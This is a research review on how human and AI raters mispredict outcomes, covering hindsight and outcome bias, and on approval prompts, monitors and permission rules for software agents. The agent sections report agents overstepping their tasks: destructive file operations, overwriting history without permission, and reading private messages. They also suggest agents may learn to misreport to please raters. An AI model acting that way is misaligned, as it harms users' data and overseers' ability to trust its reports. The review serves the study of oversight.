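In the second study, which was about particular events, 69 students and alumni at Stanford named the thing they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they reported how they had actually felt. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15, or about 4% of the scale each. The errors for boredom and anxiety were twice as large, and there was no significant error for sadness or disgust.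 Relative accuracy was better than in the first study. By the same rough calculation, these forecasts would rank two unpleasant events correctly about two thirds of the time. However, the sample was small, and the evening survey began with a question about whether the event had gone as expected, which may have influenced the later answers.

An earlier meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling also found that people's forecasts were poor in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms. "Accurate" overstates the result, because the average correlation across 16 studies was 0.28, which again corresponds to about 59% of pairs in the right order.

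This distinction affects which kind of rating a developer should collect. If raters overestimate every outcome by the same amount, b, each score is wrong by b, but the difference between two scores is still correct, because (v₁ + b) − (v₂ + b) = v₁ − v₂. In the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to fit their reward model, adding the same amount to both clips' rewards leaves the predicted choice unchanged. Even if raters double every value, they will still prefer the better outcome. But the error does not cancel when a user has to allow or refuse a single action, or when a rater scores driving on a scale from 0 to 10, because there is no second option to compare.

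Comparing two options protects against an error only when the error affects both alike. Suppose one agent deletes a playlist and another adds a confirmation box the user must click every morning. If the user would get over losing the playlist within days but never get used to the box, a rater who forgets about adaptation will exaggerate the first harm but not the second, and may well pick the wrong agent.

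### Options look more different side by side

Comparing options also introduces error. People often predict and choose while comparing several options, which psychologists call *joint evaluation*, but they usually live with only one, which is closer to *single evaluation*. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued in *Distinction Bias* that this mismatch leads people to mispredict their feelings. A shopper comparing two laptops may pay extra for a slightly brighter screen and never notice the brightness again after taking the laptop home.

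*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments. In the first, people imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 books. Those who saw the scenarios together expected bigger differences in happiness between 80 and 160 books, and between 160 and 240, than were found when people judged each scenario alone. They did not exaggerate differences in kind. This matched the original finding. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication and records the overall outcome as mixed. Everyone in the experiment imagined the book sales, so it shows that joint and single judgments differ, but not that single judgments match how people feel about real sales.

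Pairwise rating is joint evaluation, so a developer who switches from scores to comparisons to escape the impact bias may introduce this bias instead. The replication suggests that raters exaggerate differences in amount more than differences in kind. This can make the worse option win, which would not happen if they exaggerated every difference equally. Suppose one coding agent finishes in 20 minutes and another takes 40 but writes code that is easier to understand. In daily use, the saved time is worth 1 to the user and the clearer code is worth 2, so the slower agent is better. If seeing "20" beside "40" makes the time seem worth 3, the faster agent wins, and training will then favour speed over clarity. Length, speed and the number of files changed are all easy to compare in this way.

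### Imagining someone else's feelings

Annotators usually score outcomes for strangers, so they may not even know whether an outcome would please or upset the user. When students in the election study imagined Obama winning, his supporters predicted their happiness would be about 7.5 out of 9, while McCain's supporters predicted about 3. A rater who doesn't know which side a user is on can't work out how the user would feel by imagining the outcome more carefully.

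In Moeck and colleagues' data, participants' average positive feelings had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Even a rater who knew the overall average and guessed it for everyone would miss a typical individual by around 13 points, several times the 2 to 3 points by which people overestimated their own feelings the next day. The comparison is rough because these are differences in mood, not in reactions to a particular event, but it suggests that for everyday outcomes, not knowing the user causes larger errors than the impact bias.

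These errors become systematic when the raters all differ from the users in the same way. For example, annotators who are comfortable with a command line might all underestimate how much an error message frightens a beginner.

People may also mispredict their own reactions to an AI system. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, are a hard case because their effect comes from hundreds of small conversations. Whether one is good for somebody depends on how often they feel better or worse over months, and people forecast frequency less well than intensity. Moeck and colleagues' phone surveys would be a good way to measure the error. A developer could ask new users each evening how they expect to feel the next day with the chatbot and without it, choose at random whether they get access, and then ask them during the day how they feel. (How satisfaction with a chatbot's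 advice changes once people have acted on it is a separate matter, which comes up later with training.)

### Corrections to test

The best-known remedy for focalism is to broaden attention. In the football study, fans who first worked out how much time they would spend on classes, meals and friends in the days after the game made less extreme predictions, though they still overestimated. *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* also reports an experimental manipulation that reduced biased forecasts, mainly among people who were thinking most about other events in their lives. A rater could list what else the user has to do this week before scoring the harm of a lost file. This takes minutes, so it suits a small number of serious cases but is unrealistic for contractors who answer every few seconds. It could also make ratings less accurate where projection has already led the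 rater to underestimate the harm.

Clarifying the question is a simple way to reduce overestimation. Levine and colleagues asked 181 students to predict how happy they would be in general in the week after an exam result. Some first answered two short questions about how happy they would be with the grade itself and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students made more moderate predictions. For a disappointing grade, they predicted happiness of 5.14 out of 9, compared with 4.33 for the others, and for a better grade than expected, 7.38 compared with 8.44. Across the experiment, the clarification reduced overestimation. A rating form could likewise ask "How annoyed will the user be when they notice?" before "How much will this affect their week?"

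To check for exaggerated differences, a developer can have some raters compare two options while others each score only one. If the gap between the options is much larger in the comparisons than in the separate average scores, the side-by-side display is probably adding to it. Some raters are more generous than others, so each separately scored option needs many raters assigned at random. Neither method shows which gap is right, so the developer also needs to hear from people who have used one option for some time.

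Raters could replace some of their imagining with reports from users who have experienced the outcome. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from another woman's report of dating the same man than from his photograph and profile. The women did not expect this, so raters may ignore such reports unless the rating form makes them prominent. For an AI action, the equivalent would be a report of how earlier users felt a week after an agent did the same thing to their files. Those users need to resemble the user the rater is scoring for. The developer should ask a random sample of them, because people who lost something are more likely to report their experience unprompted.

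## What changes when raters are shown the outcome

A developer who distrusts ratings based on imagined consequences can collect them after the outcome, when users no longer have to guess what will happen or how much they will mind. If the question is how things turned out, this works well on average. In the earlier example of the old backup, where one user in ten suffers a serious loss, the reports would average −1.1, the same as the ideal score. But a reliable average requires many reports. With only ten, there is a 35% chance that none of the users lost anything, in which case the average would be +1.

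Often the developer instead wants to know whether the action was a good decision given what the agent could have known. To answer that, the rater has to set aside what happened, and people are bad at this. Once they know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This is *hindsight bias*. They also let the outcome change their opinion of a decision even when they already knew everything relevant to it, including the risks. This is *outcome bias*. Hindsight bias changes the probabilities in the sum for the ideal score, while outcome bias changes the final score even if the probabilities stay fixed.

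### Outcomes seem likelier afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, with four ways it might have ended. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each also told that a different ending was the true one, which was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated the probability of each ending from the information in the account.

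Students who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who thought it had happened put it at 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students rated the reported outcome as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The less likely an outcome seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose proportionally. If raters react in the same way, learning of a rare disaster will distort their estimates proportionally more than learning of a routine success.

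Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some defeats, and students who believed the Gurkas had won gave it less. A rater who knows that an agent destroyed a database may likewise see an obvious warning in a log line that would otherwise look routine.

Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high. When students guessed how others who hadn't been told the ending had answered, their estimates were 8.7 points too high. In a related study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later recalled their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities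 they had given to events they believed had happened. A developer who wants to know what raters thought before they learned the outcome therefore needs a record made at that time.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Chen and colleagues also repeated a later experiment about predictions, using 608 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists this as a success, with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites meta-analyses of 122 and 95 studies, and the larger one concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions. The bias is probably real, but it may not be 10 points in a developer's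 own raters.

Hindsight bias can also make later foresight ratings worse. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a failure to notice how much an event has changed one's view of the world, which leaves people overconfident. A rater who reviews last month's accidents and thinks each was obvious may overestimate their ability to spot the next one.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

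To separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, researchers have to tell people the risk. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Twenty students rated the thinking behind this decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

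The same students rated both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which probably made the effect smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one version. The effect was 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other, compared with original estimates of 0.21 to 0.53. It was still about 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, although that estimate is imprecise.

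People may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the story included. Baron and Hershey addressed this by using bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the bettor can't have extra information. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

Raters also took account of bets he hadn't made. When he chose the certain $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the bet would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. A developer who shows raters how two alternative actions turned out may therefore let luck affect the chosen action's score twice, through its own result and through the result of the rejected action.

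### The flood experiment

In the experiment most like a rating task, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students whether the city of Duluth should pay for an operator in winter to raise a drawbridge if the river threatened to flood. Each student listened to a half-hour recording with slides. Some heard a planning meeting held before any flood. Others heard a trial in which the owner of a flooded bakery was suing the city. The city had decided against an operator, and a barge and ice had blocked the river under the bridge. The same actors gave nearly the same evidence in both recordings.

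The students also had to follow a rule that an operator was worth paying for only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year, since the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. The judge told the trial groups to use only what the city knew when it made its decision.

| Group | Students | Thought an operator was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning meeting, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
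| Trial, after the flood | 26 | 57.7% |
| Trial, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56.0% |

Most of the students who knew about the flood found the city negligent for a decision that three quarters of the planning group had also made. The judge's warning, which reminded students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently, made no real difference. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in studies where this approach had worked, people had to state reasons or list facts supporting other outcomes, while these students only had to think about other outcomes.

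The trial groups also gave higher probabilities for a flood, but the estimates changed little among students who reached the same verdict. Among students who wanted an operator, the average was 15.9% before the flood and 17.8% after it. Among those who did not, it was 7.0% before and 6.5% after. Some students may have reached a verdict first and then picked a number on the side of 10% that matched it. Raters could do the same on a form that shows a cut-off beside the probability question, so it would be safer to ask for the probability without showing the cut-off.

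The experiment doesn't show which group was right. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, or about 8%, but it had never risen as high as the new bridge. Witnesses also disagreed about how often boats broke loose. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the planning group may have underestimated a flood that hadn't happened yet. The setting may also matter, since a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame.

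Everyone in the trial groups heard about a disaster, but most of an agent's actions end without incident. Raters who see a representative set of outcomes may become too lenient about risky actions that happened to go well, and too harsh about the few that didn't.

A later experiment gives more hope that people can set an outcome aside. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people short stories with two possible outcomes, such as a chemical making a hurricane stronger or weaker. When the page included the actual outcome, people gave it an average probability of 58.9%, despite instructions to answer as if they didn't know it. The next page showed the same story without the outcome and repeated the instruction to ignore it. Their average fell to 49.2%, close to the 49.8% people gave when they didn't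 know the outcome.

People were told to ignore the outcome both times, so the improvement probably came from removing it from the page and asking again. Part of the improvement lasted two weeks. The 64 people who returned then gave the actual outcome an average probability of 54.2% in stories they had last judged without it on the page, and 63.2% in stories they had last judged with it. These averages don't show that anyone recovered the forecast they would have made without knowing the outcome, because people who gave up and guessed between two outcomes would also say 50%. A few lines about a hurricane are also probably easier to reconsider than half an hour of evidence about a flooded bakery.

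The participants had little idea which of their answers the outcome had influenced, so asking raters whether they were biased is unlikely to help.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

Using the outcome is not always a mistake. Suppose a careless action causes harm 10% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time, and the rater thinks an agent is equally likely to have been careless or careful. Then harm occurs. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence,

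P(careless, given harm) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.91.

The rater should now be 91% sure that the agent was careless, and would be wrong to ignore the harm. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts should consider outcomes more often because a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision if bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do.

How likely it is that a harmful action was careless depends on how common carelessness was to begin with. If only 5% of the agent's actions are careless, the same harm makes carelessness 34% likely, so the agent was probably careful and unlucky. A rater who infers carelessness from the harm alone would then usually be wrong.

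Harmless outcomes are much weaker evidence. If the rater starts with a 50% probability that the agent was careless and nothing goes wrong, that probability falls only to 48%. Ten harmless outcomes in a row would lower it only to 28%, assuming the agent was either careless every time or careful every time.

The calculation applies only while the rater doesn't know how the agent made its decision. If the rater reads in the log that the agent checked the folder and made a copy before deleting anything, they already know it was careful, and a later loss doesn't change that. The same is true of the roulette bets, where everyone knew the odds. In both cases, lowering the score because of the result is outcome bias.

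Most real logs fall in between, and the outcome can help raters check them. *Hindsight Evidence* gives the example of a police officer who searches a car and claims to have smelled burnt marijuana. The claim is more believable if the search turns up marijuana than if it doesn't. Similarly, if an agent reports that no program was using a folder, and a program crashes as soon as the folder disappears, the rater has reason to doubt the report. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them. This could apply to an agent trained on ratings, which may have learned to write reports that raters like.

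People can also learn from an outcome when they judge the next decision. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where you learn something about the rest from each card. If a deletion destroys something important and nobody could have known about the danger, a rater can reasonably consider the next deletion riskier without lowering the score of the first.

Most people seem to agree that an outcome shouldn't change their view of how likely it was. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen wrote a story about a strawberry farmer who spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens for the farm's workers. In one version the river stays low. In the other it floods, killing a worker and two children. When 84 people read both versions side by side, about four in five rated the chance of a flood within five points of each other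 for the two farmers, but only about half gave them the same punishment.

Asking raters "How much should we penalise this?" therefore invites them to count the damage more than asking "How risky was this, given what the agent knew?" Many people think that punishment should depend partly on results, so a developer who asks about punishment can expect answers that take results into account.

### Remedies

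Kneer and Skoczen also tested three ways of reducing the effect of the outcome, in experiments where each person read about only one farmer. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more harshly people judged the farmer whose land flooded.

| Remedy | Chance of a flood | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimate the chance before learning the outcome | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
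| Read both endings, then learn which one happened | 0.29* | 0.12* | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hear an expert put the chance at 5% | 0.10* | 0.28* | 0.38 | 0.63 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

**Rating before and after.** Having the same person estimate the chance of an outcome before learning it did little to reduce the outcome's influence on their later estimate, and the improvement over no remedy was not statistically significant. Similarly, Salmen and colleagues found that people who had just given an outcome a 49.8% chance raised their estimate to 62.8% on learning that it had happened. An early rating is still worth collecting because the outcome can't have influenced it. A developer can use the early rating to judge the decision and the later one to learn how things turned out.

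Showing people the other ending worked better than the judge's warning, at least for their ratings of negligence and of the chance of a flood. In a second story, about a driver who speeds through a junction, it also removed the outcome's effect on blame. It may have worked better because people read a specific alternative and didn't have to invent one. For an AI action, a world model could write the ending that didn't happen.

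**Stating the risk.** The expert's figure almost eliminated the effect on the estimated chance of a flood, unsurprisingly, since it practically gave people the answer. It also roughly halved the effects on blame and punishment. But Baron and Hershey's students knew the risk of the operation and still rated the doctor lower when the patient died, so we can't expect a stated risk to remove outcome bias completely.

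How much of the outcome effect a correct risk figure removes depends on how outcomes affect blame. Kneer and Skoczen's analysis suggests that people blame the farmer more after a flood mainly because the flood then seems more foreseeable, which makes the farmer seem more negligent. A correct risk figure should prevent most of that added blame. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that outcome and hindsight effects on people's evaluations of decisions are independent. If so, correcting the probability would leave the outcome effect in place. The blame that remained after the expert spoke fits their view better.

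The figure also has to be right. Kneer and Skoczen warn that expert evidence can be very suggestive, and raters would probably follow a wrong figure as readily as a right one. The figure should come from records of similar actions, never from the agent under review.

Kamin and Rachlinski think hiding the outcome may be the only way to eliminate hindsight bias completely. In court, jurors would decide whether someone was negligent before hearing about the harm. But they can guess that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial. Someone reviewing a supposedly blind "incident" would make the same guess, so a developer should mix the accidents with ordinary cases.

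The outcome is easier to hide in software than in court. If a log records everything the agent had read, a developer can cut it off just before the action and give the rater the rest later. Because the outcome can also provide fair evidence, the rater could score the shortened log first, then see the outcome and note whether it casts doubt on anything the agent reported. The form should keep this note separate from the original score.

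Kamin and Rachlinski describe earlier studies in which simpler measures did not work. Researchers urged people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers or warned them about the bias.

### AI judges

Developers also use language models as raters, and a model that reads an agent's whole log will usually see how the task ended. There is less evidence about hindsight bias in these AI judges than in people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) mentions two earlier studies. Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

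The paper also includes its own experiment, which closely follows Fischhoff's design. It compares the probabilities that models give before an outcome with those they reconstruct afterwards, with and without an instruction to ignore what happened. As the title indicates, asking a model for several estimates does not reliably correct its biases in general.

More capable models may not solve the problem either. Evidence is mixed on whether they show less *anchoring*, a related bias in which an estimate shifts towards a number seen earlier. The paper cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, and one by Lou and Sun (2026) that found it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were instructed to ignore the number.

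*Fallacy oversight* is the closest thing to outcome bias in the usual lists of AI judges' faults. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as overlooking errors in the reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. Such a judge would give full marks to an agent that deletes a folder without checking it and happens to break nothing. Developers who train on those marks will reward the agent for skipping the check.

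Tests of AI judges can miss these errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including the effects of an answer's length and position, but not hindsight or outcome bias. Even strong judges were highly susceptible to several of the 12, though the models named in the paper, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best. A good score on such a test is no evidence that a judge can separate a decision from its outcome.

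A developer can easily hide an outcome from an AI judge, whereas a person who has seen it can't forget it on request. The developer starts a fresh copy of the model and gives it only the part of the log that comes before the action. Unless the event was in its training data, that copy has no information about what happened. The developer can then give the full log to another copy and compare the two scores. If the shortened log contained everything relevant to the decision, any consistent difference between the scores is an error caused by seeing the outcome.

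## Approving the actions of software agents

An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse an agent's next action. The answer is a foresight rating with only two possible scores. People usually have a few seconds to give it, are often in the middle of other work, and have to work out the action's effect for themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent security designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. More informative displays exist, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, but products rarely use them for commands.

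### Deciding from a command

Even an expert may be unable to tell what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file setup.py contains. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt included too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports had both problems). The reports are public complaints, so they show ways approval can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

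The two problems are connected, because people who can't learn anything from a prompt have little reason to keep reading prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

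Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so people protecting real work may do better. But the lack of risk doesn't explain why the testers got worse during a session, since they had nothing at risk at the start either.

Users of the same agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its individual permission requests. Perhaps people judge consequences better from a plan, but they may also reject plans over matters of taste.

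Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. A developer who later trains a model on these approvals should therefore not assume that each one was a considered judgment.

Reducing the number of approval prompts helps only if the remaining prompts cover the right actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, and actions the system had allowed without asking accounted for 0.25 of the 0.31. The ranking of the policies depended on an assumption about how quickly the simulated approvers tired.

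### Stating the consequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved this recipient, and the agent is allowed to send files. But the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which the user didn't want to share.

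Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting requests like this one. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about unsafe requests. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in time order. The fourth combined the same facts into a single statement of the consequence, just above the buttons. In the invoice case, the user read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The user still had to decide whether this broke the original instruction.

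| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Replacing the full log with the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by another 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for the task and its position in the session, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Assembling the facts probably helped, but it may have made no difference. The researchers also hadn't registered this analysis in advance, so it is exploratory. The evidence that the statement saved time is a little stronger. The estimated saving was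 about 5 seconds per decision, and the interval just excludes zero.

The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short for these cases and suggest showing the chain of files as a diagram.

Better information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Compared with the plain prompt, the consequence statement led to 37 fewer unsafe approvals and 7 fewer legitimate ones, so it stopped about five unsafe actions for each extra legitimate one refused. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and people approved each kind at the same rates as in the experiment, they would refuse about 19 more legitimate requests for each extra unsafe one they stopped. The statement would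 then be worthwhile if a harmful action did more than 19 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal.

The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, refused it much less often than Hossain's volunteers refused unsafe requests with a plain prompt.

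The statements in the experiment were also correct. In practice, a program has to work out which files came from which, and will sometimes fail. Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported that it lacked evidence on the other 6. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 of 80 with complete records but only 51 of 80 when records were incomplete. A confident but wrong statement could mislead people more than a plain prompt does, and the researchers have yet to test whether users would notice the error.

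The same monitor can block an action without human approval. With one agent, this cut runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, and with another from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. If a program can reliably recognise a violation, a developer should let it block the action and reserve human review for cases the program flags as uncertain.

### Previews and emulated tools

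The consequence statement summarises what the agent has done and is about to do, but it doesn't predict what will follow. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose that agents show users several simulated futures before they commit to a decision. For example, a traveller asked to approve a cheap flight with a one-hour connection would see that it has a 30% risk of delay, and that a later flight costs $50 more but has no such risk. The traveller would then be judging the flight with simulated hindsight.

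This is only a proposal. He and Lim report no test with users, and the flight figures are illustrative. They warn that language models may invent events, leave out important dependencies or make predictions that are too optimistic. They also point out that comparing several futures takes effort, and approvers already have little to spare.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested previews on agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, letting nine models consult a world model before acting. In the games, navigation and robot tasks, the world model was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most of the models still did worse on average with it than without it, except for those in the GPT-5 family. Some models consulted the world model less than 1% of the time, and agents misused about 15% of its predictions. The main difficulties were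 deciding when to simulate, interpreting the prediction and using it in the next decision.

Those models are now old, and stronger ones may predict better. But *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (November 2026) found little gain for agents that already had tutorials. People approving actions would also have to interpret a preview and decide how far to rely on it, so even an accurate one may not improve their decisions. In the same paper, the agent may mark a simulated result as feasible, rejected or unknown, but never as verified. That rule would also suit an approval screen.

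An *emulated tool* imitates the response of a real one without causing its effects. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model writes the tools' responses, so an agent can try several plans and then carry out a successful one with the real tools. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), the agent proposes five actions, the world model predicts the screen that would follow each, and the agent picks one. In both cases the agent sees the preview, so neither result shows how well a person would decide with it.

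A preview for people would have to be especially accurate about failures, because the approver most needs to foresee those. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared emulated versions of 14 workplace tools with 50 records of the real tools in use, half of them failures, after restoring the conditions that each real tool had started from. Its emulator's replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as those from a simpler emulator, which tended to return generic error messages. A user who sees "operation failed" in a preview can't tell whether the real action would stop harmlessly or leave a job half done.

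Emulation also lets developers collect ratings of actions that would be too dangerous to carry out. ToolEmu, a test environment described in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), has 144 cases across 36 sets of emulated tools, including tools for bank transfers, medical records and door locks. If an agent unlocks the wrong door in the emulation, a rater can read the predicted consequences without any real door being unlocked.

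### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

A system can often let an agent change files and have the user review the result before it becomes permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can then see which files changed, but still has to predict whether they will later want any of the original files back.

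The researchers gave the coding agent Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a formatting command that also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, which showed it a list of changed files after each command, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other.

In the 3 tasks where the agent had YoloFS but didn't correct the damage, it treated the damage as part of the task. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS held these changes for a user to review, but no users took part, so we don't know whether a person would have noticed. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and damage would be harder to spot in a list of several hundred changed files.

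Staging also reduces interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and its success rate was about the same.

But staging files does nothing about effects elsewhere. It can't recall an email that a command has sent or undo an agent's reading of a password. YoloFS therefore lets users require a prompt before an agent reads sensitive files. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action reversible if another action can return the world to its earlier state, and irreversible if nothing can compensate for it at an acceptable cost. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few current systems can undo external effects such as payments.

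Whether someone can undo an action also depends on whether the system saved the earlier state and what has changed since, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) showed in experiments with files and databases. In *Can You Undo It?*, they sorted 536 tools into five levels of reversibility and applied their rules for requiring approval to 2,158 recorded agent runs. The rules required approval of the relevant action in all 29 runs that could be linked to an attack, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes did so in 18. Their rules also added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs.

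### Rules set in advance

Users could also decide once what an agent may do, based on consequences they understand, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

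One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules made protection worse. People who had set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than people who decided every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved more. They had approved by hand 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was included.

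Selection could explain part of the difference in approval, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But it can't explain the difference for the lounge pass, which 19 of 35 people (54%) in the rules group approved by hand, compared with 32% of those who decided every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. Yan also added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since a traveller might be glad of the lounge pass.

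A "never" rule does settle the matter if the system recognises the consequence. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Rules also need to cover totals. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, a limit on single payments failed to stop a series of small ones until the researchers added a limit on the total.

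Developers can write such rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty rules about effects such as irreversible loss or sending data outside the company. A model applies them to each action that simpler checks don't settle. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history.

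### Confidence without accuracy

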